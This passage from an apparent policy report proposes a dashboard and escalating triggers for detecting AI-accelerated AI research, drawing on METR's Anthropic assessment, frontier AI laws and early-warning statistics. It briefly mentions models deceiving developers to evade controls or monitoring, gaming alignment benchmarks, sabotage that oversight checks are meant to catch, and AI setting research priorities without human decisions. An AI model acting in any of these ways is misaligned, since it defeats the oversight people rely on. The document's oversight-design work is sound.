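The public cannot check the evidence on what holds AI progress back, one of a dashboard's four main questions. Lorica reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis behind this finding. METR also says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so another evaluator with the same files might have reached a different conclusion.

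Readers also cannot judge whether the fifteen or so interviewees were typical of Anthropic's researchers, or whether the records METR received were complete.

A dashboard can still use such findings if it labels the evidence. Three labels would be enough: "public", "private but described" and "withheld". The index trend would be labelled "public" and the finding on bottlenecks "withheld". Mowshowitz wants Congress to see the full report and supports the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic. Elected officials could then check METR's judgement even if the public version stayed redacted.

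### Making outside assessment routine

A single assessment of one company gives a dashboard only one data point. METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) described a plan to periodically assess each company as a whole and combine the results into public assessments of the industry. METR followed this model in its early 2026 pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It wrote a private report for each company, and the companies could approve which non-public evidence appeared in the public version but had no editorial control. METR tentatively planned to repeat the exercise in late 2026.

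METR has also published a proposal for giving the public better information about the risk of people losing control of frontier AI. The terms of its Anthropic assessment suggest that, at a minimum, the evaluator in any such arrangement should control the conclusions, and readers should be told where redactions affected those conclusions.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) announced that a team from METR, an outside evaluator, had begun to receive access similar to an employee's. *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026), an article on a Japanese news site, reports that the team's six members can use internal tools and systems almost as freely as Anthropic's own risk assessment staff. They also have company hardware and office space, and Anthropic cannot veto publication of their risk analysis.

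Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture as evaluators, and is in early talks with several other organisations, including Hugging Face. It says it cannot publish everything relevant to safety because some information would help malicious actors and some, such as details of compute and training, is commercially sensitive. Evaluators would instead study the private material and publish evidence and reasoned conclusions.

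In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) worries that talk of auditing is premature, because companies do not make structured, standardised claims about risk that an auditor could confirm or refute. Financial auditors apply accounting rules, but an evaluator of takeoff risk has to decide what to measure as well as whether the measurement is right. If the evidence stays private, other researchers cannot examine those decisions or turn them into standards.

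Having several evaluators would help most if at least two of them examined the same question independently. If METR and another organisation both studied the redacted evidence on bottlenecks and disagreed, readers would learn that the conclusion depended heavily on judgement. Dividing the topics among evaluators would cover more ground but wouldn't provide this check. SecureBio, for example, specialises in biological risks, so it probably adds little to the assessment of research acceleration.

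Evaluators also need to be able to deliver bad news. Anthropic says evaluators should not hold equity in the company they evaluate, and METR's refusal of payment removes another conflict of interest. But METR still needs the company's permission to return, and any evaluator in that position has a reason to avoid upsetting the company. Anthropic has signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators, but a pledge gives evaluators less security than a legal right of access would.

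### What the law requires

The main laws on frontier AI cover incidents, risk assessments and training compute. None of them specifically requires a company to report how much of its research AI does, how much AI speeds up that research, or how fast the company is making progress.

| Law | Status in early December 2026 | Most relevant duties | Who receives the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Summaries of catastrophic risk assessments for internal use; critical safety incidents within 15 days | State officials |
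| New York's RAISE Act | Signed in December 2025, with effect from 1 January 2027 | Published safety protocols; safety incidents within 72 hours | The public for protocols, state officials for incidents |
| EU AI Act | Duties for general-purpose models since August 2025, enforcement since August 2026 | Records of training compute; for the most capable models, risk assessments and serious incidents | The European Commission's AI Office, partly on request |
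| EU code of practice | Voluntary, published in July 2025 | Reports on each of the most capable models, including the risk of losing control | The AI Office |

SB 53 comes closest to covering takeoff risk. As Chan and colleagues note, each large developer must describe how it assesses and manages catastrophic risk from the internal use of its models. It must also send summaries of its assessments to California's Office of Emergency Services every three months, unless it sets another reasonable schedule. Developers must also report incidents in which a model deceives them to get around controls or monitoring, if the behaviour shows a materially higher catastrophic risk and occurs outside a test designed to provoke it. This category is a narrower version of Chan and colleagues' metric for subversion incidents.

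From 2027, the office must also publish a yearly report of anonymised incident totals. These are useful for checking a dashboard's older entries but arrive too late to serve as a warning. SB 53 also leaves out most of the 2026 Claude models because its threshold is 10^26 operations. The EU's threshold for the most capable models is 10^25, so it should cover more of them.

Chan and colleagues observe that many frontier companies stopped disclosing pretraining compute in 2024, although the EU AI Act requires some disclosure. Most of the information disclosed under the Act goes to regulators, so it will not fill the gap in public databases. The Act also exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, which may leave out models that a company keeps for its own research. The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%...*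 (August 2026) reports that the Commission can now evaluate models itself, so it no longer has to rely only on what companies submit.

Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) describes three major US federal proposals, none of which had become law by 4 December. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations, let the government block dangerous models and leave stronger state laws in place.

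- Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards.
- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company released an advanced model. Approval at release would come too late to warn of a model that had already spent months speeding up research inside the company.
- The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow.

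The SAFE AI Act would affect a dashboard most. Evaluators would no longer need an invitation, and a limit on the growth of capabilities would require an agreed way to measure that growth. But most of its measures would take effect 18 months after it became law. Even if it had become law in December 2026, they would not begin until June 2028, three months after OpenAI's target date for an automated AI researcher.

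### How reporting can distort the data

Figures can be inaccurate even with legal duties and good access. Chan and colleagues recognise that companies would collect most of the metrics themselves, which makes the results hard to verify. They suggest that independent organisations corroborate the results, or that companies hire outsiders to collect some of the data with a standard method.

Selective release can mislead even when every published figure is true. Suppose a company measures uplift in four equally good ways, each with a random error of about five percentage points. Always publishing the highest result will overstate uplift by about five points on average, and always publishing the lowest, perhaps for fear of regulation, will understate it by as much. Word choice can have a similar effect, as in Anthropic's August risk report, whose public wording was more reassuring than its private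 estimate.

Scheduled publication is the best check on this. The company commits in advance to a list of indicators and a date, then publishes every result on that date, including the disappointing ones. If it leaves out a result, the dashboard shows "not reported" instead of repeating the previous value.

Outside reviewers should also ask what a report omits. Anthropic's February risk report relied substantially on non-public evidence, including internal research evaluations and monitoring for signs of acceleration. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* states that METR did not review whether it was appropriate to leave this evidence out. A reader who saw only that an outside organisation had reviewed the report could easily assume that the review covered the omissions.

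Changes in definition are harder to notice, because the indicator may keep its name. Chan and colleagues quote an earlier version of Anthropic's threshold for automated research, which was based on compressing "two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". By July 2026 Anthropic had changed the baseline to the fastest pace sustained before AI contributed much, which is normally harder to double than an average over several years.

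Each indicator therefore needs a written definition with a version number. When a company changes a definition, it should report the indicator under both versions for at least a year so that readers can see how much of any movement comes from the new definition. Reviewers can keep a similar record so that corrections don't hide earlier mistakes. When METR expected Anthropic to revise the February report in response to its criticism, METR published its original review alongside an updated one and recommended the original to readers.

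Auditing a sample of a company's records can catch plain errors, such as the missing survey answer that Anthropic counted as a negative. If 5% of the records are wrong, a random sample of only 60 has about a 95% chance of including at least one of the errors. The auditor has to draw the sample, because a company that picks the records can avoid the bad ones.

A sample also cannot reveal records that are missing from the list. Auditors can look for these by comparing the report with records from a separate system that the company needs for other purposes. If the logs of scheduled computing jobs show 100 units of agent use and the report accounts for 80, the company has to explain the other 20.

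People may also change their behaviour once they know what a dashboard measures. Anthropic says that its eightfold rise in lines of code almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, and that it does not reward staff for the number of lines they write. If it did, the line count would soon become an even worse measure of productivity. Giving managers targets for the share of research that AI leads would cause the same problem, since staff could relabel shared work as AI-led. Companies should keep these indicators out of pay and promotion decisions, and auditors should interview staff about a few sampled tasks to check that the labels match what happened.

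Developers can train a model on test questions without meaning to. Chan and colleagues warn that questions from public sources such as GitHub can end up in training data. Cotra says it is hard to tell whether a company's training has made a model better behaved or has taught it to game the alignment benchmarks. The best check is a set of tests that an outside organisation keeps private. If a model gains 20 points on the public tests and only 5 on private ones of similar difficulty, most of the public gain probably comes from familiarity with the tests. The organisation has to replace the private tests from time to time, because a company that runs them on its own computers can record the questions.

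## Reading the indicators together and setting triggers

Accurate indicators can show different trends. METR found that Anthropic's capability index has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did before. But according to IFP (the Institute for Progress, a US think tank), Epoch AI's benchmarking showed no recent speed-up as of August 2026. Both can be right because Anthropic's index includes the company's unreleased models, while Epoch AI's benchmarking covers released models from the whole industry. A dashboard needs rules for reading such results together and deciding when to act on them.

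### One score or a panel

One option is to combine the indicators into a single score. Nardo, Saisana and colleagues (2008) wrote the standard guidance, the *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators*, for the OECD and the European Commission. They accept that the public can follow one score more easily than a long list, but warn that a single score can hide a serious failing in one area and invite simplistic conclusions. They advise testing how much the score depends on the weight given to each indicator.

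In this invented example, both indicators run from 0 to 100 and a higher number is more worrying.

| | Spring | Autumn |
|---|---|---|
| AI's share of research | 40 | 70 |
| Oversight gap | 60 | 40 |
| Score with equal weights | 50 | 55 |
| Score with 30% on AI's share and 70% on the oversight gap | 54 | 49 |

The combined score shows risk rising with equal weights, but falling if AI's share has a weight below 40%. No measurement can show whether the correct weight is above or below that threshold. The choice of scale can also reverse the result. If the maintainers stretched the scale for AI's share so that its readings became 20 and 35, the equally weighted score would fall from 40 to 37.5 instead of rising.

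A takeoff dashboard should keep its four questions separate rather than combining them into a single score. A single score works better when its components measure roughly the same thing, as the benchmarks in the Epoch Capabilities Index do. Pace and oversight are different things, and improvement in one does not cancel deterioration in the other.

GLOBAÏA's *Faster Than Oversight*, a public online observatory, also uses a panel. It opens with eight headline numbers that link to more detail. Every chart lists its source and the date of its data. The capability index and METR's time horizon refresh automatically each month, and GLOBAÏA updates the other series periodically.

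The observatory's dates and credits are worth copying, but some of its series are less suitable for early warning. It puts spending on AI capability at 700 to 1,400 times spending on safety, but the safety figure is GLOBAÏA's own estimate. Its incident list includes one example per type of failure per year, so the number of entries cannot show a trend. GLOBAÏA discloses both points in its notes. A dashboard meant to prompt action also needs trigger levels, and setting them requires some idea of how often an alarm is right.

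### How economists judge early warnings

Economists faced a similar problem with currency crises. *Leading Indicators of Currency Crises* (Kaminsky, Lizondo and Reinhart, 1998) studied 76 crises in 20 countries between 1970 and 1995. It tested 15 monthly indicators, including exports, share prices and the real exchange rate. An indicator gave a signal when it crossed a threshold based on the country's own history, and the paper checked whether a crisis followed within 24 months.

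| | Crisis within 24 months | No crisis within 24 months |
|---|---|---|
| Signal | Hit (A) | False alarm (B) |
| No signal | Miss (C) | Correct silence (D) |

Each letter stands for a number of months. The measure of quality is:

noise-to-signal ratio = [B / (B + D)] ÷ [A / (A + C)]

An indicator with a noise-to-signal ratio of 1 gives signals just as often in calm periods as before crises, so a useful indicator has a ratio well below 1. Kaminsky and colleagues chose the threshold for each indicator that gave the lowest ratio. The real exchange rate did best, at 0.19, with signals in about a quarter of the months before crises and about 5% of other months. On average, the indicators first gave signals 12 to 18 months before a crisis, which left governments time to act.

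Even with 76 cases, the method worked less well on new data. *Are Currency Crises Predictable?* (Berg and Pattillo, 1999) tested it on the Asian crisis of 1997 and found that it did better than guessing, but that most of its alarms were false.

Nobody can calculate these ratios for takeoff. There are no past cases, so A and C are both zero and the hit rate is undefined. Lead time is unknown for the same reason.

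False alarms are slightly easier to study, because analysts can apply a trigger to earlier years and see when it would have gone off. The speed-up with reasoning models in 2024 would have set off a trigger based on Epoch AI's index or METR's time horizons, although AI was not yet doing much of the research. But if a takeoff follows in 2027, someone could argue that the 2024 alarms were early hits, because there is no agreed limit on how soon a takeoff must follow an alarm, comparable to the 24-month window economists use.

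### What a second alarm adds

Even without measured hit rates, a dashboard's maintainers can work out how much several alarms together should change their minds. The numbers in this example are invented.

Suppose a takeoff has a 10% chance of beginning within a year, and a capability index gives an alarm in 80% of cases where one is coming and 20% of cases where none is. Out of 1,000 such situations, 100 lead to a takeoff and 900 do not. The index gives 80 correct alarms and 180 false ones, so an alarm raises the probability of a takeoff from 10% to 80 out of 260, or 31%.

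If we add records of researchers' time, which have the same hit and false-alarm rates as the index, the result depends on whether their errors are independent of the index's errors.

| Evidence | Takeoff follows | No takeoff | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 900 | 10% |
| Alarm from the index | 80 | 180 | 31% |
| Alarm from both, with independent errors | 64 | 36 | 64% |
| Alarm from both, with the time records copying the index half the time | 72 | 108 | 40% |
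| Alarm from both, with the time records always copying the index | 80 | 180 | 31% |
| Alarm from the index, none from independent time records | 16 | 144 | 10% |

An indicator that duplicates another adds no information, while an independent indicator that does not trigger can fully offset one that does. The starting probability matters just as much. Someone who starts at 1% reaches only 14% after two independent alarms, so two people with different starting probabilities can agree on every reading and still disagree about what to do.

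### Which real indicators share a source

Many of the available indicators are less independent than they look.

| Readings that seem separate | What they share | A more independent check |
|---|---|---|
| METR's twofold estimate, Anthropic's own estimate of acceleration, and news reports of either | Anthropic's internal data | Records from another company |
| Anthropic's capability index and Epoch AI's | The statistical method and public test scores | New tests that no developer has seen |
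| Epoch AI's index and METR's time horizons | A move to harder reasoning tests around 2024 | Performance on real work |
| AI-led research, blocked actions and safety compute at Anthropic | One company's records and definitions | An outside evaluator's sample of the same records |
| Epoch AI's compute data, the Stanford AI Index and GLOBAÏA's compute charts | Epoch AI's research | Companies' own disclosures |

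AP, Bot Mutiny and Lorica all reported the doubling of Anthropic's pace, but all three relied on METR's assessment, so they count as one piece of evidence. OpenAI's rising task success rate is better corroboration that AI is taking over research, because it comes from another company's records. It measures completed tasks rather than the pace of progress, so it does not confirm the doubling. A dashboard can prevent double counting by listing the original data behind each row and grouping rows that depend on the same data.

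### Why two points cannot give a date

Anthropic's figure for AI-led research rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August. Taking the February figure as 1%, that is about 4.2 percentage points a month. If it kept rising at that rate, it would reach 100% around February 2028.

Adoption often follows an S-shaped logistic curve instead, starting slowly, speeding up and then levelling off. On this curve, ln(p / (1 − p)) grows steadily, where p is the share. It rose from −4.60 to −1.05 in six months, or 0.59 a month. At that rate, it would take another five and a half months to reach 2.20, which corresponds to a 90% share.

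| Month | Straight line | Logistic curve |
|---|---|---|
| August 2026 | 26% | 26% |
| October 2026 | 34% | 53% |
| December 2026 | 43% | 79% |
| February 2027 | 51% | 92% |
| February 2028 | 100% | Over 99% |

The same two points give 90% in early 2027 or 100% a year later. The logistic date also depends on the February figure, which Anthropic gave only as less than 1%. If it was 0.5%, the curve would reach 90% about a month sooner. A curve that levels off at 60% would fit the two points equally well, in which case AI would never lead the remaining 40%.

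One more reading would do a lot to show which curve is right. If Anthropic reported around 43% for December, the steep curve would look wrong, and a figure near 80% would rule out the straight line. A dashboard should therefore show each curve's prediction for the next update rather than a distant date for full automation.

Published extrapolations vary just as much, partly because they predict different events.

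| Forecast | Predicted event | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Cotra's "naive extrapolation", in which acceleration compounds | Superintelligence | Within a year of November 2026 |
| Benjamin Todd's extension of Anthropic's data | Claude leads the company's research | Mid-2027 |
| The same extension | Plausibly near full automation | End of 2027 |
| Statements by the leaders of OpenAI and Anthropic | Full automation of AI research | By 2028 |
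| METR's simple forecasting model | AI automates over 99% of AI research tasks | By 2032 |

Mowshowitz quotes Todd's forecast, and IFP gives the company and METR dates. Todd's dates fall between the straight line and the logistic curve. Cotra says her result depends on each gain in speed producing further gains, which is the disputed part of the feedback loop.

Narayanan, a computer scientist who often criticises AI forecasts, rejects this use of Anthropic's chart. Narayanan expects people to keep the hard-to-specify tasks that connect the others, so there would be no sudden change even if the chart showed AI leading 100% of tasks. The precedent is software engineering, where many teams now let AI write nearly all their code. These teams release software moderately faster, but the benefit to users remains unclear.

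The precedent is a good reason not to treat reaching 100% as the moment of takeoff. It is weaker evidence that little will change, since sceptical forecasts have a poor recent record. Mowshowitz notes that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, well below METR's central estimate for Anthropic.

### What pairs of indicators can diagnose

A rise in one indicator usually has several explanations. A related indicator can often rule some of them out.

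| Reading | Read with | Likely meaning | What to check next |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI has a larger part in major decisions | More errors that review missed | Oversight is weakening where mistakes cost most | Who approved the decisions, and on what evidence |
| AI leads more of the research | No change in the pace of progress | Something else is limiting progress, or the extra work has little value | Compute for experiments and researchers' time |
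| Progress speeds up | No change in AI's share of the work | New methods or more compute are the main cause | What changed in training |
| Test scores rise | Poor results on real work | The tests are too tidy, or the AI lacks context | Results on new tasks from real projects |

Chan and colleagues give AI's part in high-stakes decisions and defects in AI-produced work as their example of metrics that are more alarming together. The two risks multiply. If AI analysis settles 10 of every 100 major decisions, and 2% of those analyses contain a serious error that nobody notices at the time, about one major decision in 500 rests on a bad analysis. If AI settles 30 of every 100 and the error rate rises to 4%, about one in 83 does. That is six times as many, although neither indicator rose more than threefold. A company can count these errors only by re-examining old decisions, so this warning will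 always come somewhat late.

Sceptics expect automation to rise without speeding up progress. Narayanan calls one version of this pattern the "production-progress paradox", in which individual researchers produce more while science as a whole slows down. AI could make the paradox worse if everybody uses similar models and their ideas converge. IFP also thinks that full automation might only keep capabilities growing at their present rate. The pattern is reassuring about pace, but only while the bottleneck on progress lasts, and oversight may still be weakening.

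AI models' test scores don't currently match their performance on real work. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *Our latest work* announced a trial of six models on real tasks from its own staff. None met the organisation's standard for an employee, not even Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the top two models on its capability index. Yet IFP describes an experiment on an open problem in AI safety in which Anthropic's models improved performance by 97%, against 23% for two human researchers with a similar amount of time. An agent can be very good at raising a measurable score and still fail at a job that has no defined score. A dashboard that included only one of these results would be misleading.

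### The four parts of a trigger

A trigger is a decision made in advance about what to do when an indicator reaches a certain level. It needs to specify the level, how long the indicator must stay there, who decides, and what action follows. If any of these is missing, people will have to argue about it during an emergency.

The level should depend on the cost of the response. If a false alarm and a missed takeoff have known costs, it is worth acting when:

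probability of takeoff > cost of a false alarm / (cost of a false alarm + cost of a miss)

The harm from a miss here is the harm that the action would have prevented. If that harm is 19 times as great as the harm from a needless request for data, the request is justified once the probability reaches 5%. If a needless slowdown would do as much harm as it might prevent, it is justified only above 50%. In the invented example, one alarm (31%) would justify the request, and two independent alarms (64%) would also justify the slowdown. Nobody knows how large these harms really are, but the formula shows why a dashboard should have several triggers with increasingly severe responses.

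Waiting for a second reading reduces false alarms but takes time. If progress is running at twice the baseline pace, six months' worth of ordinary progress happens during a three-month wait for confirmation. At five times the pace, 15 months' worth does. A second monthly reading of the same index also adds less information than it seems to, because it includes mostly the same models and tests. Checking a different kind of data is faster and more informative.

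The levels below are matters of judgement, and "pace" means the pace of progress compared with METR's baseline of March 2024 to October 2025.

| Response | Level | Persistence | Who decides | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closer look | Pace of at least 1.5×, or a company stops reporting a key indicator | One reading | The dashboard's maintainers | The company has two weeks to supply data and explain any change |
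| Outside assessment | Pace of at least 2×, and more AI-led work or higher uplift in separate records | Two monthly readings | An independent evaluator | Staff interviews and a check of internal records, with a report to the government within a month |
| Reallocation | Lower end of the range for pace above 2×, with AI a plausible main cause and oversight getting worse | One outside check, within two weeks | A government body, after hearing the company and the evaluator | Compute moves from the riskiest automated research to safety work and customers |
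| Immediate stop | AI sets research priorities or starts a full training run without a human decision | One confirmed case | The company, with a government review afterwards | People take back the decision and the company reports the incident |

The company should not be the only judge of whether a trigger that would heavily restrict it has been met, because its competitors would carry on while it held back. The immediate stop is an exception because speed matters more there. The stop also reflects Narayanan's view that a closed loop, in which AI improves AI without people, is a more important and practical target for regulation than compute thresholds.

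Congress has a related bill, the AI Incident Reporting Act of June 2026. According to IFP, a company would have to file a report if an internal model showed, without prompting, that it could "materially accelerate" AI research. The trigger covers models the public never sees, but the word "materially" leaves a lot to the company's judgement.

Each trigger also needs a condition for ending the response. A reallocation could end after three months in which planted sabotage is caught at least as often as before and defects do not rise. Anthropic expects its published measurements to shift if companies coordinated on a slower pace, so the same indicators could help show whether a reallocation was happening.

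### The if-then proposal and the case against slowing

In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to "pace" automated AI development. IFP responded with a more specific proposal, in which the government would identify the kinds of automated research that could cause severe harm and set thresholds for them. If research crossed a threshold, companies would have incentives to move resources into safety research, protecting society from AI's effects, or wider use of existing AI.

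IFP wants the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department, to draft the guidelines in consultation with AI companies, chipmakers and evaluators such as METR. The guidelines would cover risk thresholds, the human oversight that automated research needs, and how to divide resources between capabilities and safety. IFP thinks the planning is valuable in itself, but does not argue that present levels of automation justify a slowdown or ask anyone to commit to a particular plan yet.

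There are serious objections to slowing AI research. Faster progress could bring economic growth and cures for diseases, and slowing down because of a false alarm would delay those benefits. A country or company that slowed down alone could fall behind less cautious rivals, and governments would probably need new technology to verify an international agreement. A regulator with power over AI research could also misuse it. And the evidence that automation speeds up progress across the industry is still limited.

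IFP answers the first objection by arguing that pacing need not reduce innovation. Capabilities could still improve much faster than today, and compute moved out of automated research could serve customers or help develop new medicines. IFP also fears that, without a plan, a frightened public would demand cruder measures, such as a ban on data centres. This is a good reason to prepare triggers early, when doing so takes little effort. Neither argument resolves the concern about rivals, so IFP devotes several of its 23 recommendations to verification and to extending the US lead.

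The proposal gives no numbers, and crossing a threshold would trigger only "consideration" of a response. It would also be hard to confirm that a company had moved its compute to safety work. Bot Mutiny reports that METR had planned to check how Anthropic divides its compute between capabilities and safety, but that Anthropic dropped the check midway, before METR had reached a conclusion. Governments would need such a check before they could rely on companies to reallocate compute.

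### A sample dashboard

This is how the dashboard could look on 5 December 2026. "Described" means that the public has an account of the company's records but not the records themselves, and "withheld" means that the public version omits the most important evidence. The survey of AI's effect on people's work is by METR (2026).

| Question | Indicator | Latest value | Earlier value or range | Source and evidence |
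|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's share | Research that AI leads at Anthropic | 26% (August 2026) | Under 1% in February | IT之家; described |
| AI's share | Two-to-four-hour tasks that OpenAI's agents finish unaided | 46% (October 2026) | 23% in March | OpenAI; described |
| AI's share | 50% time horizon of the best public models | About a working week (November 2026) | Doubles about every 3.6 months | Faisal, on METR's tests; public |
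| AI's share | Code changes that AI mostly wrote and mostly reviewed | Not reported | | |
| Pace | Progress at Anthropic | About 2× (October 2026) | 1.3× to 3× | Bot Mutiny, on METR's assessment; withheld |
| Pace | The same index with all developers included | 1.4× (October 2026) | | Bot Mutiny; described |
| Pace | Compute needed for a fixed capability | Falls about 6× a year (December 2025) | 1× to 50× | Ho and colleagues; public |
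| Pace | Gain in the value of people's work, by their own estimate | 1.4× to 2× (published May 2026) | Forecast of 2.5× for March 2027 | METR; opinion survey |
| Pace | Uplift in a current controlled trial | Not reported | | |
| Limits | Growth in training compute | 5× a year (November 2026) | 4× to 6× | Epoch AI; public |
| Limits | Compute for experiments | Not reported | | |
| Limits | Researchers' time by activity | Not reported | | |
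| Limits | Obstacles to further acceleration over the next year | None obvious (October 2026) | | Lorica, on METR's assessment; withheld |
| Oversight | Flagged agent transcripts that people review at Anthropic | About 50 of 100,000 a week (September 2026) | | IT之家; described |
| Oversight | Safety's share of research compute at Anthropic | 6% (13–20 July 2026) | | Anthropic; described |
| Oversight | Planted sabotage that checks catch | Not reported | | |
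| Oversight | Serious defects in AI-produced work | Not reported | | |
| Threshold | Anthropic's twofold acceleration | July models plausibly crossed it (METR, November 2026) | Not crossed (Anthropic, August 2026) | METR; described |

These values meet the trigger for a closer look. Anthropic's pace of about 2× and sharp rise in AI-led research also reach the level for an outside assessment, but that trigger needs two monthly readings of the pace and the dashboard has only one. METR's work at Anthropic has already provided an assessment of this kind. The trigger for reallocation is not met, because the lower end of METR's range is 1.3×. The oversight condition for reallocation cannot be tested, because no company has reported the two figures that would show whether checks are getting worse. Under the rules above, the maintainers would next ask for those figures.

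Public evidence does not trigger the immediate stop either. Anthropic rated none of its research as fully autonomous in August, and METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training by itself. But researchers told METR that they saw "signs of life", so this is the row of the trigger table to recheck whenever a company starts using a stronger internal model.
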